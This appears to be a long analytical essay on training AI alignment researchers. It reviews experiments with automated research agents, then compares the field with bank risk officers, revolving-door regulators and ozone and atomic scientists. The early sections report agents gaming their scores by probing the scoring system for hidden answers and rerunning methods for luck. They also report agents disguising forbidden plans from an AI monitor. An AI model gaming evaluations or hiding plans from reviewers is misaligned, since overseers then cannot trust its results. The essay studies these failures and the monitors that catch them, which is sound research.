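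The agents also cheated in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. On a maths task, they noticed that the most common answer to a problem was often correct, so they could do well without using the weak teacher. On a coding task, they ran the programs to see which ones worked. An agent also recovered hidden answers from the scoring system by changing a single prediction, resubmitting everything, and checking whether the score went up. The researchers patched the system, and the agents found new tricks. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was as strict as about ten across hundreds of hours of work.

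Some of the honest ideas also did poorly on new tasks or models. The researchers tried two of them on the maths and coding tasks. The best one worked on both, while the other worked on maths but failed on code. They then took an idea that had scored 0.78 on the small models and tried it on Claude Sonnet 4, one of Anthropic's commercial models. It gained half a point, too little to distinguish from chance. They suspected that they had implemented it badly and did not think the failure was fundamental.

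This illustrates the readiness argument fairly well. Anyone looking only at the score would have thought the problem was nearly solved. People had to notice the cheating and try the ideas elsewhere. But the researchers said they spent far less time understanding and checking the agents' solutions than they would have spent inventing them. They expected this to change if people keep rewarding AI systems only for results, since the systems may then produce ideas that nobody can follow.

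### Ten alignment failures and 28 researchers

*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026), an Anthropic project, aimed to reduce the human share of the work further. It describes an agent that repairs safety failures in language models with minimal human intervention. The agent reduced flattery, political bias and one kind of jailbreak (a trick for getting a model to ignore its rules), and did better than methods that don't adapt as they go.

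That August, a larger experiment compared agents with experienced people. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner set teams of five agents to work on ten failures, including flattery, lying under pressure and helping with disguised harmful requests. An agent read the literature, proposed a training method and wrote a short paper about it before seeing any result. It then trained a small model for about half an hour and received a score.

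The score rewarded methods that improved every test for a given failure. It was a geometric mean, which multiplies the results together before taking a root, so a single zero makes the whole score zero. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two tests and none of it on a third would score 0, although its ordinary average would be 53%. People chose the tests and inspected about 25 examples and 25 model responses for each one. The choice of tests mattered because when agents optimised for only one, their methods didn't generalise.

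For the human baseline, 28 researchers supplied 30 ideas for seven of the failures, spending up to eight hours on them. All had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on one of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to get ahead. On deception, Anthropic reported that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers closed 20%.

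However, the agents could see how their ideas performed and improve them, while the 28 researchers could not. The agents' published score was also the best of about 150 attempts. If all the methods were equally good and their scores differed only by luck, the best of 150 would still be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average, while the best of four, roughly the number of human ideas per failure, would be only about one standard deviation above it. Chen and colleagues acknowledged both problems and did not treat the result as a direct comparison. They also said that researchers at frontier companies might have done better.

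Luck can't easily explain the agents' results, because their methods improved behaviour on tests the agents had never seen and still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Every method had to pass a check that it preserved the model's general abilities, but for all ten failures the winning method made the model worse at following precise instructions. For five of them, the score fell by 9.5 to 12 points. The check missed this because it had so few test questions that it could only reliably detect drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. A supervisor who knows some statistics would ask about this before using the method on a real product.

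In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align an early version of a slightly more capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet could write training data but could not invent training methods. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version of Opus scored 65% on an automated alignment test, compared with 72% for the released version, which had gone through all of Anthropic's alignment training. This task is closer to the work a company needs, but the alignment test measured only failures people had already thought of.

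The experiment also used AI to look for cheating. A monitoring system flagged suspicious records, and Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed them and confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent reran the same method in the hope of a better score. One agent described this in its reasoning as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In eight cases, an agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the AI reviewer. Only one of the 39 methods reached the top three for its failure, and none became a published result. The true rate could be higher because the monitor may have missed some cases. Chen and colleagues also warned that their agents were not trying very hard to hide their cheating.

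### Whether expertise helps

Human directions helped the agents in April but not in August. In the later experiment, 30 runs started from a human researcher's idea and in another 30 the agents chose their own, and the two groups did about equally well. Giving five agents five different human ideas didn't help either.

One explanation is that the newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, needed less guidance than Opus 4.6. Another is that the tasks differed. The August agents began by surveying earlier research, and flattery and jailbreaks have a large literature, so even the agents given no human idea drew on a lot of human work. The April agents benefited mainly from being spread across different topics, and a random list of topics might have worked nearly as well. Either way, choosing an approach to a well-defined problem looks like a poor skill to build a career on. Choosing the problem and deciding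 how to measure success still seem to be human jobs, and Wen and colleagues expect designing evaluations to become the main bottleneck.

None of this shows whether an expert supervisor does better than a novice. The 28 researchers proposed ideas but didn't supervise anyone, and neither experiment had a group of beginners. The closest evidence comes from ordinary programming. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 sessions with its coding tool, Claude Code, from about 235,000 people, partly to find out whether people without formal coding experience can direct an agent through complex work. It regards these data as early signals. Even if such people clearly can, that would not settle the question for alignment, because checking whether an argument about superintelligence holds is beyond a novice who can see whether a program runs.

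A direct test would be fairly cheap. Researchers could take 50 AI-written alignment papers, plant a serious error in half of them, and ask experienced alignment researchers, recent MATS graduates, ordinary machine learning engineers and students to find the errors, with AI help allowed. If the engineers caught as many errors as the alignment researchers, companies could recruit supervisors from a much larger profession, and the readiness argument for training alignment researchers would be much weaker.

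The engineers might do quite well on empirical papers. They need experience with machine learning and some suspicion, but no theory of alignment, to notice that an agent has run a program to get its answer or has picked the luckiest of 150 results. The alignment researchers should have a bigger advantage in deciding what to test. An engineer may be satisfied that a model no longer lies on the benchmark, while someone who has spent a year on deception would also ask whether the model has learned to recognise the benchmark. It would be good to measure this advantage before spending a lot of money on it.

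The experiments do suggest that training should teach students to design benchmarks, break other people's or work out why a result failed to transfer, since the researchers had to do this work themselves. Although students' own results could be worthless under either kind of training, learning to get a higher score on a known benchmark seems less useful because agents now do that for $4 an hour, not counting the cost of the chips that run the experiments.

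### Newcomers who may never catch up

In March 2026, a commenter guessed that half of new entrants would never catch up with AI in research ability, and described them as below the "intelligence escape velocity". The commenter expected AI to outperform top human experts by 2028.

A toy calculation illustrates the worry. Suppose AI starts with half a newcomer's research ability and doubles it every six months, while the newcomer improves by 50% a year. The AI overtakes the newcomer after about eight and a half months. A senior researcher who starts eight times better than the newcomer and improves by 10% a year stays ahead for a little over two years. These numbers are invented, but for a wide range of others, AI that improves much faster than people also overtakes the experts not long after the beginners.

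So the objection applies to the whole workforce, not only to new entrants. If people can only supervise researchers less able than themselves, training more of them gains very little time. But checking research is often easier than doing it. A mathematician can follow a proof they could never have found, and Wen's team understood the agents' methods much faster than they could have invented them. Falling behind the agents matters most for conceptual work, where finding a subtle mistake may take as much skill as writing the argument.

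One commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* replied that people learn with AI too. The commenter said that the field attracts very able people who will already be using models to improve themselves, and that nobody needs five years of research experience to contribute when a model can fill the gaps. The person they were replying to agreed about the five years but still thought people would need some minimum knowledge of AI safety.

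This reply is convincing about the gap between newcomers and experienced researchers, since a good AI tutor probably helps a beginner more than an expert. The tutor does less to close the gap between newcomers and AI systems, which improve at least as fast as the tutor. A newcomer who lets an agent do all the difficult parts of a project may also finish it without learning how to judge a project.

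Timing is a more serious problem for beginners. Bergal has seen many people start doing useful work within a year, and another commenter has seen even high school students do so. Someone who started in March 2026 and needed a year would be ready in March 2027, with nine months left before 2028. Someone who starts in December 2026 would be ready just as 2028 begins. If the commenter is right about 2028, the readiness argument now favours people who already have most of the training. If AI that outperforms top experts takes until 2032, beginners have plenty of time.

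Another reply was that people in the field do most of their good through activities other than research. That may be a good reason to recruit them, but it can't support the readiness argument, which is about people who direct research.

### How many supervisors are useful

The number of people a company needs depends on how much they have to read. The agents in the August experiment produced 1,601 methods. If reading one method carefully takes two hours (an invented figure), reading them all would take one person 3,202 hours, or about 80 working weeks. But nobody had to read them all, because the scores showed which method was best for each of the ten failures. Reading those ten would take 20 hours, or half a working week.

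If the work has no trustworthy score, people have to judge all of it to find the ten best results, and the same amount of output takes about 20 people a month. Automation may therefore leave a large workforce little to do on measurable problems while creating a great deal of work on problems that are hard to measure. A good new benchmark makes one of those hard problems measurable, so the one person who designs it can save the work of 19 others.

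When computing power is scarce, a few excellent researchers are more useful than many average ones. Chen and colleagues expect some failures to appear only when a model works on a task for days, which would make each experiment take much longer than half an hour. Suppose a company can run ten such experiments a month. If an excellent researcher picks five useful ones and an average researcher picks two, replacing the average researcher with the excellent one gains the company three useful experiments. Hiring 40 more average researchers gains it nothing, because it can still run only ten experiments.

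If senior judgement is scarce instead, junior supervisors are useful to the extent that they can settle questions alone. Suppose ten senior researchers can each judge 20 difficult results a week. If every junior passes them five a week, they can keep up with 40 juniors. If better training lets each junior settle four of those five correctly, the same seniors can support 200. But juniors who settle results wrongly also reduce the seniors' workload, and the company may not notice the errors for a long time.

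A company might also want two people to read everything. If each reader independently catches 90% of errors, together they catch 99%. In the earlier example, this cuts the chance of a flawed safety assessment from 42% to about 5%. The improvement is much smaller if both readers tend to miss the same errors, so a second reader who trained somewhere else would probably help more than another graduate of the same programme.

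If two people read every result, a batch of 1,601 results without a trustworthy score would occupy 40 people for a month. Ten such batches a month would occupy 400 people, about two-thirds of the technical staff on McAleese's 2025 list. If AI systems could reliably discard the worst nine-tenths first, 40 people would be enough.

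## Comparative studies: risk staff and expert communities in other fields

Only a handful of companies train frontier models, too few for a statistical comparison between those that listened to their safety staff and those that didn't. There are enough banks for that comparison, and many have employed people to warn about risk since the 1990s. Scientists have also tried before to get governments to restrain dangerous technologies, notably nuclear weapons and ozone-destroying chemicals.

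### Risk chiefs in the financial crisis

A bank's risk managers are in much the same position as safety staff at an AI company. Both work for the firm whose risks they are supposed to limit, and both have to restrain the colleagues who bring in the money. David Andrukonis, a risk manager at the American mortgage company Freddie Mac, tried to alert senior management to the dangers of the company's riskier home loans but could not restrain management. Ellul and Yerramilli (2010) mentioned the case in a draft of their study of bank risk management.

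The later version, Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, covers 72 listed American banks that held 78% of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007. It uses company filings to score how strong and independent each bank's risk management was. Four of the score's six parts concern the chief risk officer: whether the bank had one, whether that person was an executive, whether they were among the five best-paid people, and how their pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two concern the board's risk committee: whether any independent member had worked in finance, and whether the committee met more often than average.

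They compared these scores with tail risk, the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. Banks that scored one standard deviation higher in 2005 and 2006 had 10.64% lower tail risk in the crisis years of 2007 and 2008. For a bank with the study's average tail risk of 4.7%, that would mean a reduction to 4.2%. The high-scoring banks also had fewer bad loans and better profits.

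The main weakness is that a cautious bank may both appoint a powerful risk chief and make safer loans, without the first causing the second. Ellul and Yerramilli found some evidence for this explanation. Banks that did badly in the 1998 Russian financial crisis had weaker risk management over the following decade, and they did not strengthen it more than other banks did. The same problem makes it hard to learn much from comparing Anthropic with OpenAI.

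Ellul and Yerramilli tried to address this in two ways. They compared each bank with itself in other years, which removes any fixed difference in culture, and the link with tail risk remained. They also predicted each bank's score from how much other banks of similar size had strengthened their risk management after 1998. A bank's own attitude to risk can't easily explain what its peers did, and the link remained here too. They concluded that changes in banks' appetite for risk probably played a part but could not explain the whole link.

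Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, studied whom banks' chief risk officers reported to. They started with 372 American banks but could find reporting lines for only about 85, mostly large ones. From July 2007 to the end of 2008, banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board had better share returns and profits than the others, while those whose chief risk officer reported to the chief executive did worse than the others. Most of the other features of risk management they examined made no clear difference.

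Aebi and colleagues acknowledged that they had no good way to tell whether a strong risk chief caused the results or the bank's culture did. They also measured returns to shareholders rather than safety for everyone else. They pointed out that a strong risk chief might lower a bank's returns in good years, when rivals take more risk without suffering losses. An AI company that delays a model while its competitors release theirs would have the same trouble justifying its decision to investors.

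### Risk officers that the law required

After the financial crisis, Congress accidentally created something close to a test that doesn't exist for AI companies, in which firms add safety staff for reasons unrelated to their attitude to risk. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee on their board, and those with at least $50 billion to have a chief risk officer as well. Some banks already had them, and others had to create them.

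Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2019), in *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*, used a sample of 94 banks to compare how risk changed in these two groups. They measured risk mainly by how much a bank's share price moved from day to day. Risk fell in both groups after the law, but no further at the banks that had to create a committee. They also compared banks just above the $10 billion threshold with banks just below it, and again found no significant effect.

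Surprisingly, banks that had to appoint a chief risk officer ended up with higher risk than expected from the comparison, by about 23% of the typical level. This result disappeared when Balasubramanyan and colleagues left out 2008 and 2009. It is also based on only four banks, and the committee result is based on 14.

Another problem is that the comparison banks had become riskier during the crisis. Suppose their share prices moved by 5% a day at the worst point, those of the banks with new risk officers moved by 4%, and both later settled at 2%. The comparison banks' risk would have fallen by three points and the other banks' by two, so the method would wrongly attribute a one-point increase in risk to the new risk officers. The study is therefore poor evidence that risk officers do harm. It is better evidence that they don't greatly reduce risk, though 14 banks are probably too few to rule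 out a reduction of around 10%, like the one Ellul and Yerramilli found.

The banks set up risk committees, appointed risk officers and wrote more about risk. The average bank used the word "risk" 170 times in its annual filing in 2005 and 322 times in 2015. Balasubramanyan and colleagues offered two explanations for why the banks' conduct didn't change with their procedures. Banks may have given the new staff no power, or some banks may have looked harder at their risks and decided to take more, while others took less.

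Pernell, Jung and Dobbin (2017), in *The Hazards of Expert Control*, reached a more worrying conclusion about risk chiefs who did have power. They studied the 157 largest American banks from 1995 to 2010 and found that banks with a chief risk officer were substantially more likely to use the riskiest kinds of derivatives, but no more likely to use the safer, traditional kinds. Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as a loan or a currency.

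In the University of Toronto's account of the study, Pernell, the lead author, gave two reasons. Risk managers had lost influence in the prosperous 1990s and won it back by promising to increase profits for a given level of risk, so they already favoured the new derivatives when they took senior jobs. Their appointment may also have led to what the researchers call moral licensing, in which other managers became less careful because someone else now seemed to be handling risk.

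A bank that planned to trade more derivatives might have appointed a chief risk officer in preparation, in which case the officer didn't cause the increase in trading. Many Canadian banks also appointed chief risk officers before the crisis but got into much less trouble, and Pernell could not explain why.

Moral licensing could affect how employees behave, whereas the usual worry about safety-washing concerns what outsiders believe. An engineer at an AI company might skip a check because the company has a safety team. If so, a larger safety team could make the rest of the company a little more careless, even if nobody uses the team for publicity.

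### Authority, board access and headcount

None of these bank studies counted risk staff, so they don't show whether fifty risk managers restrain a bank better than ten. They do suggest that giving someone the title of chief risk officer does little by itself. By Ellul and Yerramilli's broad definition, 40% of their banks had a chief risk officer in 1994 and all of them had one by 2008. Having the title therefore couldn't explain why some banks came through the crisis well and others didn't. The officers' power still varied a great deal, since they were among the five best-paid people at only 43.5% of the banks in 2009.

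When Ellul and Yerramilli split their score into its parts, lower tail risk and fewer bad loans during the crisis were associated mainly with better board oversight, and higher profits mainly with a well-paid chief risk officer. When they compared each bank with itself over the longer period, neither part alone was clearly linked to tail risk, so the combination may matter more than either. *Risk governance*, a later study of American banks, also suggests that the board matters. It found that banks whose directors adopted formal practices for deciding how much risk to accept went on to perform significantly better.

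The evidence on headcount is mostly argument, and it comes from corporate compliance departments, which are supposed to keep employees within the law. *Cadillac Compliance Breakdown*, a law review article, notes that multinational companies spent an average of $3.5 million a year on compliance and sometimes hired hundreds or even thousands of compliance officers at once, but argues that most programmes will never keep investigators away. Krawiec, a legal scholar, reviewed the research across several areas of law, found little evidence that internal compliance structures deter misconduct, and thought they might largely be window dressing that reduces a firm's legal liability.

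Bannier, Bauer and colleagues (2020) found a more favourable result in Germany. In *The Corporate Compliance Function*, they scored 150 listed firms on 24 elements of compliance that the firms reported between 2014 and 2018. Firms with higher scores had a lower risk of a large fall in their share price but a higher risk of failing to pay short-term debts, perhaps because compliance is expensive. The scores are based on what firms reported, so a firm whose employees ignore its compliance programme could still score well.

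Authority and access to the board probably matter more than headcount, though the studies of authority are much better than those of headcount. But authority isn't enough by itself, since the chief risk officers in Pernell's study had it and seem to have used it to encourage risky trades, because they were competent but had the wrong goals. A funder who wants insiders to restrain AI companies should therefore care about those insiders' beliefs as well as how senior they become. Even a concerned board member may lose a dispute, as Ilya Sutskever did over computing power for the Superalignment team.

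### People who move between regulators and firms

Governments that need experts on a technical industry often have to rely on people who move between government and that industry. Chicago Booth Review's *How “Revolving Doors” between Banks and Regulators Could Improve Oversight* (2014) describes two views of how this affects officials. In the first view, officials go easy on banks because they hope to work for them. This is regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it supervises. In the second, officials design sophisticated rules and learn them thoroughly, because a bank will pay well for someone who understands them.

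*The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* (Shive and Forster, 2017) studied financial firms that hired former employees of the Federal Reserve and other American regulators between 2001 and 2015. *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* reports that 31% of the 994 firms in that sample had at least one former regulator on the board or in senior management. In the quarter after a hire, measures of the firm's risk fell significantly and its risk management activity increased. The effect was strongest for hires from agencies that directly monitor whether financial firms take too much risk.

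Share prices rose by an average of 0.6% relative to the industry on the day a firm announced it was hiring a former regulator, according to the journal's summary. Investors may have expected the new hire to make the firm safer, or to get favours from old colleagues. The fall in risk is easier to interpret, though a firm that has already decided to become safer may hire a former regulator to help.

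The effect did not appear at unregulated firms, where it should have appeared too if former regulators simply brought good judgement with them. They may instead help because they know what the regulator will object to, and their new colleagues have a reason to listen. If so, AI safety experts would probably have less influence at companies that don't face a strong regulator.

Among the studies of banks, Brezis and Cariolle's comes closest to finding capture. They tracked moves between government and the 20 biggest diversified banks in the United States, and found that officials with the most "bureaucratic capital", meaning the knowledge and connections they built up in office, were more likely to go to the top five. They argue that this gives a few banks unequal influence and distorts the economy. But with only 20 banks, it is hard to separate the effect of these hires from the other advantages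 of being very large, and unequal influence does not prove that officials supervised any bank leniently.

Patent offices provide more direct evidence of leniency. In a 2018 paper, *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. Examiners decide thousands of similar cases, which makes favouritism easier to detect than in bank supervision. For the same reason, the result may not apply well to jobs where one official works on a few large firms for years.

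Most of the evidence seems to go against simple capture. In *The revolving door*, Zheng reviewed a growing body of research that either found no conclusive capture effect or found that officials who later moved to industry had been more aggressive regulators. Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang likewise found that American regulators who move between government and industry take more enforcement actions and manage more complex rules than those who don't. The complexity could still serve the officials' own interests, since it makes people who understand the rules more valuable.

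These studies mostly follow officials who move to firms, whereas government AI institutes recruit many of their experts from companies. The studies still weaken the case for banning everyone with industry experience. They also show that expertise can do good even when the expert does no research, since a former bank examiner is valuable for knowing how examinations work.

### The scientists behind the ozone treaty

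Belfield attributed the early successes of AI researchers' campaigns partly to the researchers being an epistemic community. In 1992, the political scientist Peter Haas had defined the term more strictly, requiring experts to share standards for judging evidence and a policy they want governments to adopt, as well as values and beliefs about causes. His definition excludes interest groups that share values and a policy but no agreed body of knowledge, and scientific disciplines whose members agree about causes but want different policies or none.

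By this definition, the people who signed *Pacing the Frontier* were not an epistemic community, because they disagreed about how dangerous the current pace was and what to do about it. Alignment researchers come closer, but they disagree about which of their methods would work on a very capable system.

Haas's best-known example concerns chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, which manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Rowland and Molina argued that CFCs were destroying the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet light. They later published evidence against their own case. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, but international talks made slow progress. In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Two years later governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve CFC production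 by the end of the century. In 1990 they strengthened it to require a complete phase-out.

In *Banning Chlorofluorocarbons*, Haas traced who held which beliefs, where they worked and when policies changed. The expert community included atmospheric scientists and like-minded officials at the US Environmental Protection Agency, the State Department and the United Nations Environment Programme. They gathered evidence, took it to governments and manufacturers, and helped write the policies. Haas thought their most important achievement was influencing the American government and DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, because this changed what every other government and firm could expect.

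The ozone science was first-rate. Rowland and Molina shared a Nobel Prize for it in 1995, and in 1987 research aircraft flew into the Antarctic ozone hole and found high levels of an ozone-destroying form of chlorine where ozone was low. The group of scientists was fairly small but well organised. About 150 contributed to the main international assessment of the mid-1980s, fewer than the number of OpenAI employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* on its first day. Their joint assessment made it harder for a reluctant government to pick whichever national report suited it.

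The treaty came thirteen years after Rowland and Molina's paper and required a cut of only half, when the ozone layer needed much more. Scientific evidence was also not the only influence on the outcome. In *Ozone Discourses*, published in 1994, Karen Litfin argued that Haas gave too much credit to scientific agreement. The negotiators in Montreal had deliberately set aside the Antarctic hole because its cause was still uncertain, but it still caused alarm, and people who could present the science usefully had great influence. DuPont also had a commercial reason to drop its opposition, since it could hope to sell the substitutes. A further weakness of Haas's account is that it covers only one case, in which the scientists succeeded.

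### The atomic scientists

The physicists who had built the atomic bomb were more famous than the ozone scientists and began with more political attention. Some of them had tried unsuccessfully to influence its use before the war ended. A group in Chicago led by James Franck proposed demonstrating the bomb in an uninhabited place. About 70 scientists signed a petition by Leo Szilard against using it on Japan without first giving Japan a chance to surrender on published terms.

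After Hiroshima, the atomic scientists organised in public. They founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* and a federation with roughly 3,000 members, which sent people to Washington to explain nuclear energy to politicians and journalists. They wanted to stop a bill that they thought would leave the army with too much control over atomic research. They won, and in 1946 Congress gave control to a civilian commission. The same law imposed severe secrecy rules that many of the scientists disliked, and the commission went on to build a very large number of bombs.

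Their larger aim was to put atomic energy under international control. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory, helped draft a plan for an international authority that would own the most dangerous materials and plants. The American government presented a modified version to the United Nations in 1946, and the Soviet Union rejected it. In October 1949 a committee of senior scientists under Oppenheimer advised against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. All eight members present agreed, but President Truman went ahead with the programme three months later.

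The committee had about as much scientific distinction and access as a group of advisers can have. But the Soviet Union had just tested its first atomic bomb, and other eminent physicists, including Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence, wanted the United States to build the hydrogen bomb. Truman could therefore overrule the committee and still have good scientists on his side.

The atomic scientists probably won in 1946 more through organisation than through new research. They had standing because they had made the bomb work, which in AI terms is closer to capabilities work than to alignment research. Jacob Coxon's resignation drew on the same kind of standing. Physics did support one important warning from the atomic scientists, who correctly predicted that other countries would soon have bombs too, but they couldn't learn from physics how to make two hostile governments trust each other.

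The number of experts who supported a cause had little effect by itself that is easy to identify. In 1958 the chemist Linus Pauling gave the United Nations a petition against nuclear tests signed by more than 11,000 scientists. Five years later the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned tests everywhere except underground. The petition may have helped, but so did the Cuban missile crisis and public fear of radioactive fallout, which scientists could measure. The ban also let the arms race continue, because testing moved underground.

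The ozone community was smaller than the atomic scientists' but won more of what it wanted, and the quality of its science is only part of the reason. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, substitutes were possible, and no country thought that giving up CFCs would put it at a military disadvantage. Still, first-rate science seems to have been close to necessary for the ozone treaty, because the case for action depended on a chemical process that nobody could see, whereas the danger of the atomic bomb was obvious in 1945 without scientific proof.

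### What carries over to AI companies

Commercial pressure is the most direct parallel with AI. Banks before 2008 faced rivals who took more risk and reported higher profits, and frontier AI companies give much the same reason for not slowing down alone. AI companies can also promote in-house experts whose advice is convenient, as banks promoted risk chiefs who favoured derivatives. For AI companies that believe they are racing China, the hydrogen bomb may be a better comparison than banking or CFCs.

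AI risk is harder to measure than bank risk or ozone loss. Economists can compare banks because bad loans and share prices eventually show which ones took too much risk, and atmospheric scientists could measure the loss of ozone over Antarctica. People who work on AI can count incidents and test failures, but they have no agreed measure of how close a company has come to losing control of a model. An outsider therefore can't easily tell whether a safety team has reduced that risk by 10% or not at all. The quality of research matters more in alignment than in banking because someone still has to invent the measures.

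Banks also have regulators who can fine them, restrict their business or close them. *Purpose Driven Compliance* (2026) observes that almost all organisations have built compliance programmes in areas where enforcement has been significant, such as bribery and money laundering, and that these programmes still tolerate some misconduct. A bank's risk manager can warn colleagues about the examiner's next visit. Safety staff at an AI company can rarely give such a warning, although the EU's AI Office now enforces some rules. They depend more on persuasion, so banking studies probably overstate what similar staff could achieve at a company with weaker supervision.

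An alignment workforce may differ most from these groups in how much time it has. The job of chief risk officer took at least 14 years to spread to all the large listed banks, and the ozone scientists needed 13 years to get their first treaty. Thirteen years from now is 2039, but some people in the field expect AI systems to outperform the best human researchers by 2028. If they are right, an alignment workforce will have to gain its influence in a small fraction of the time.
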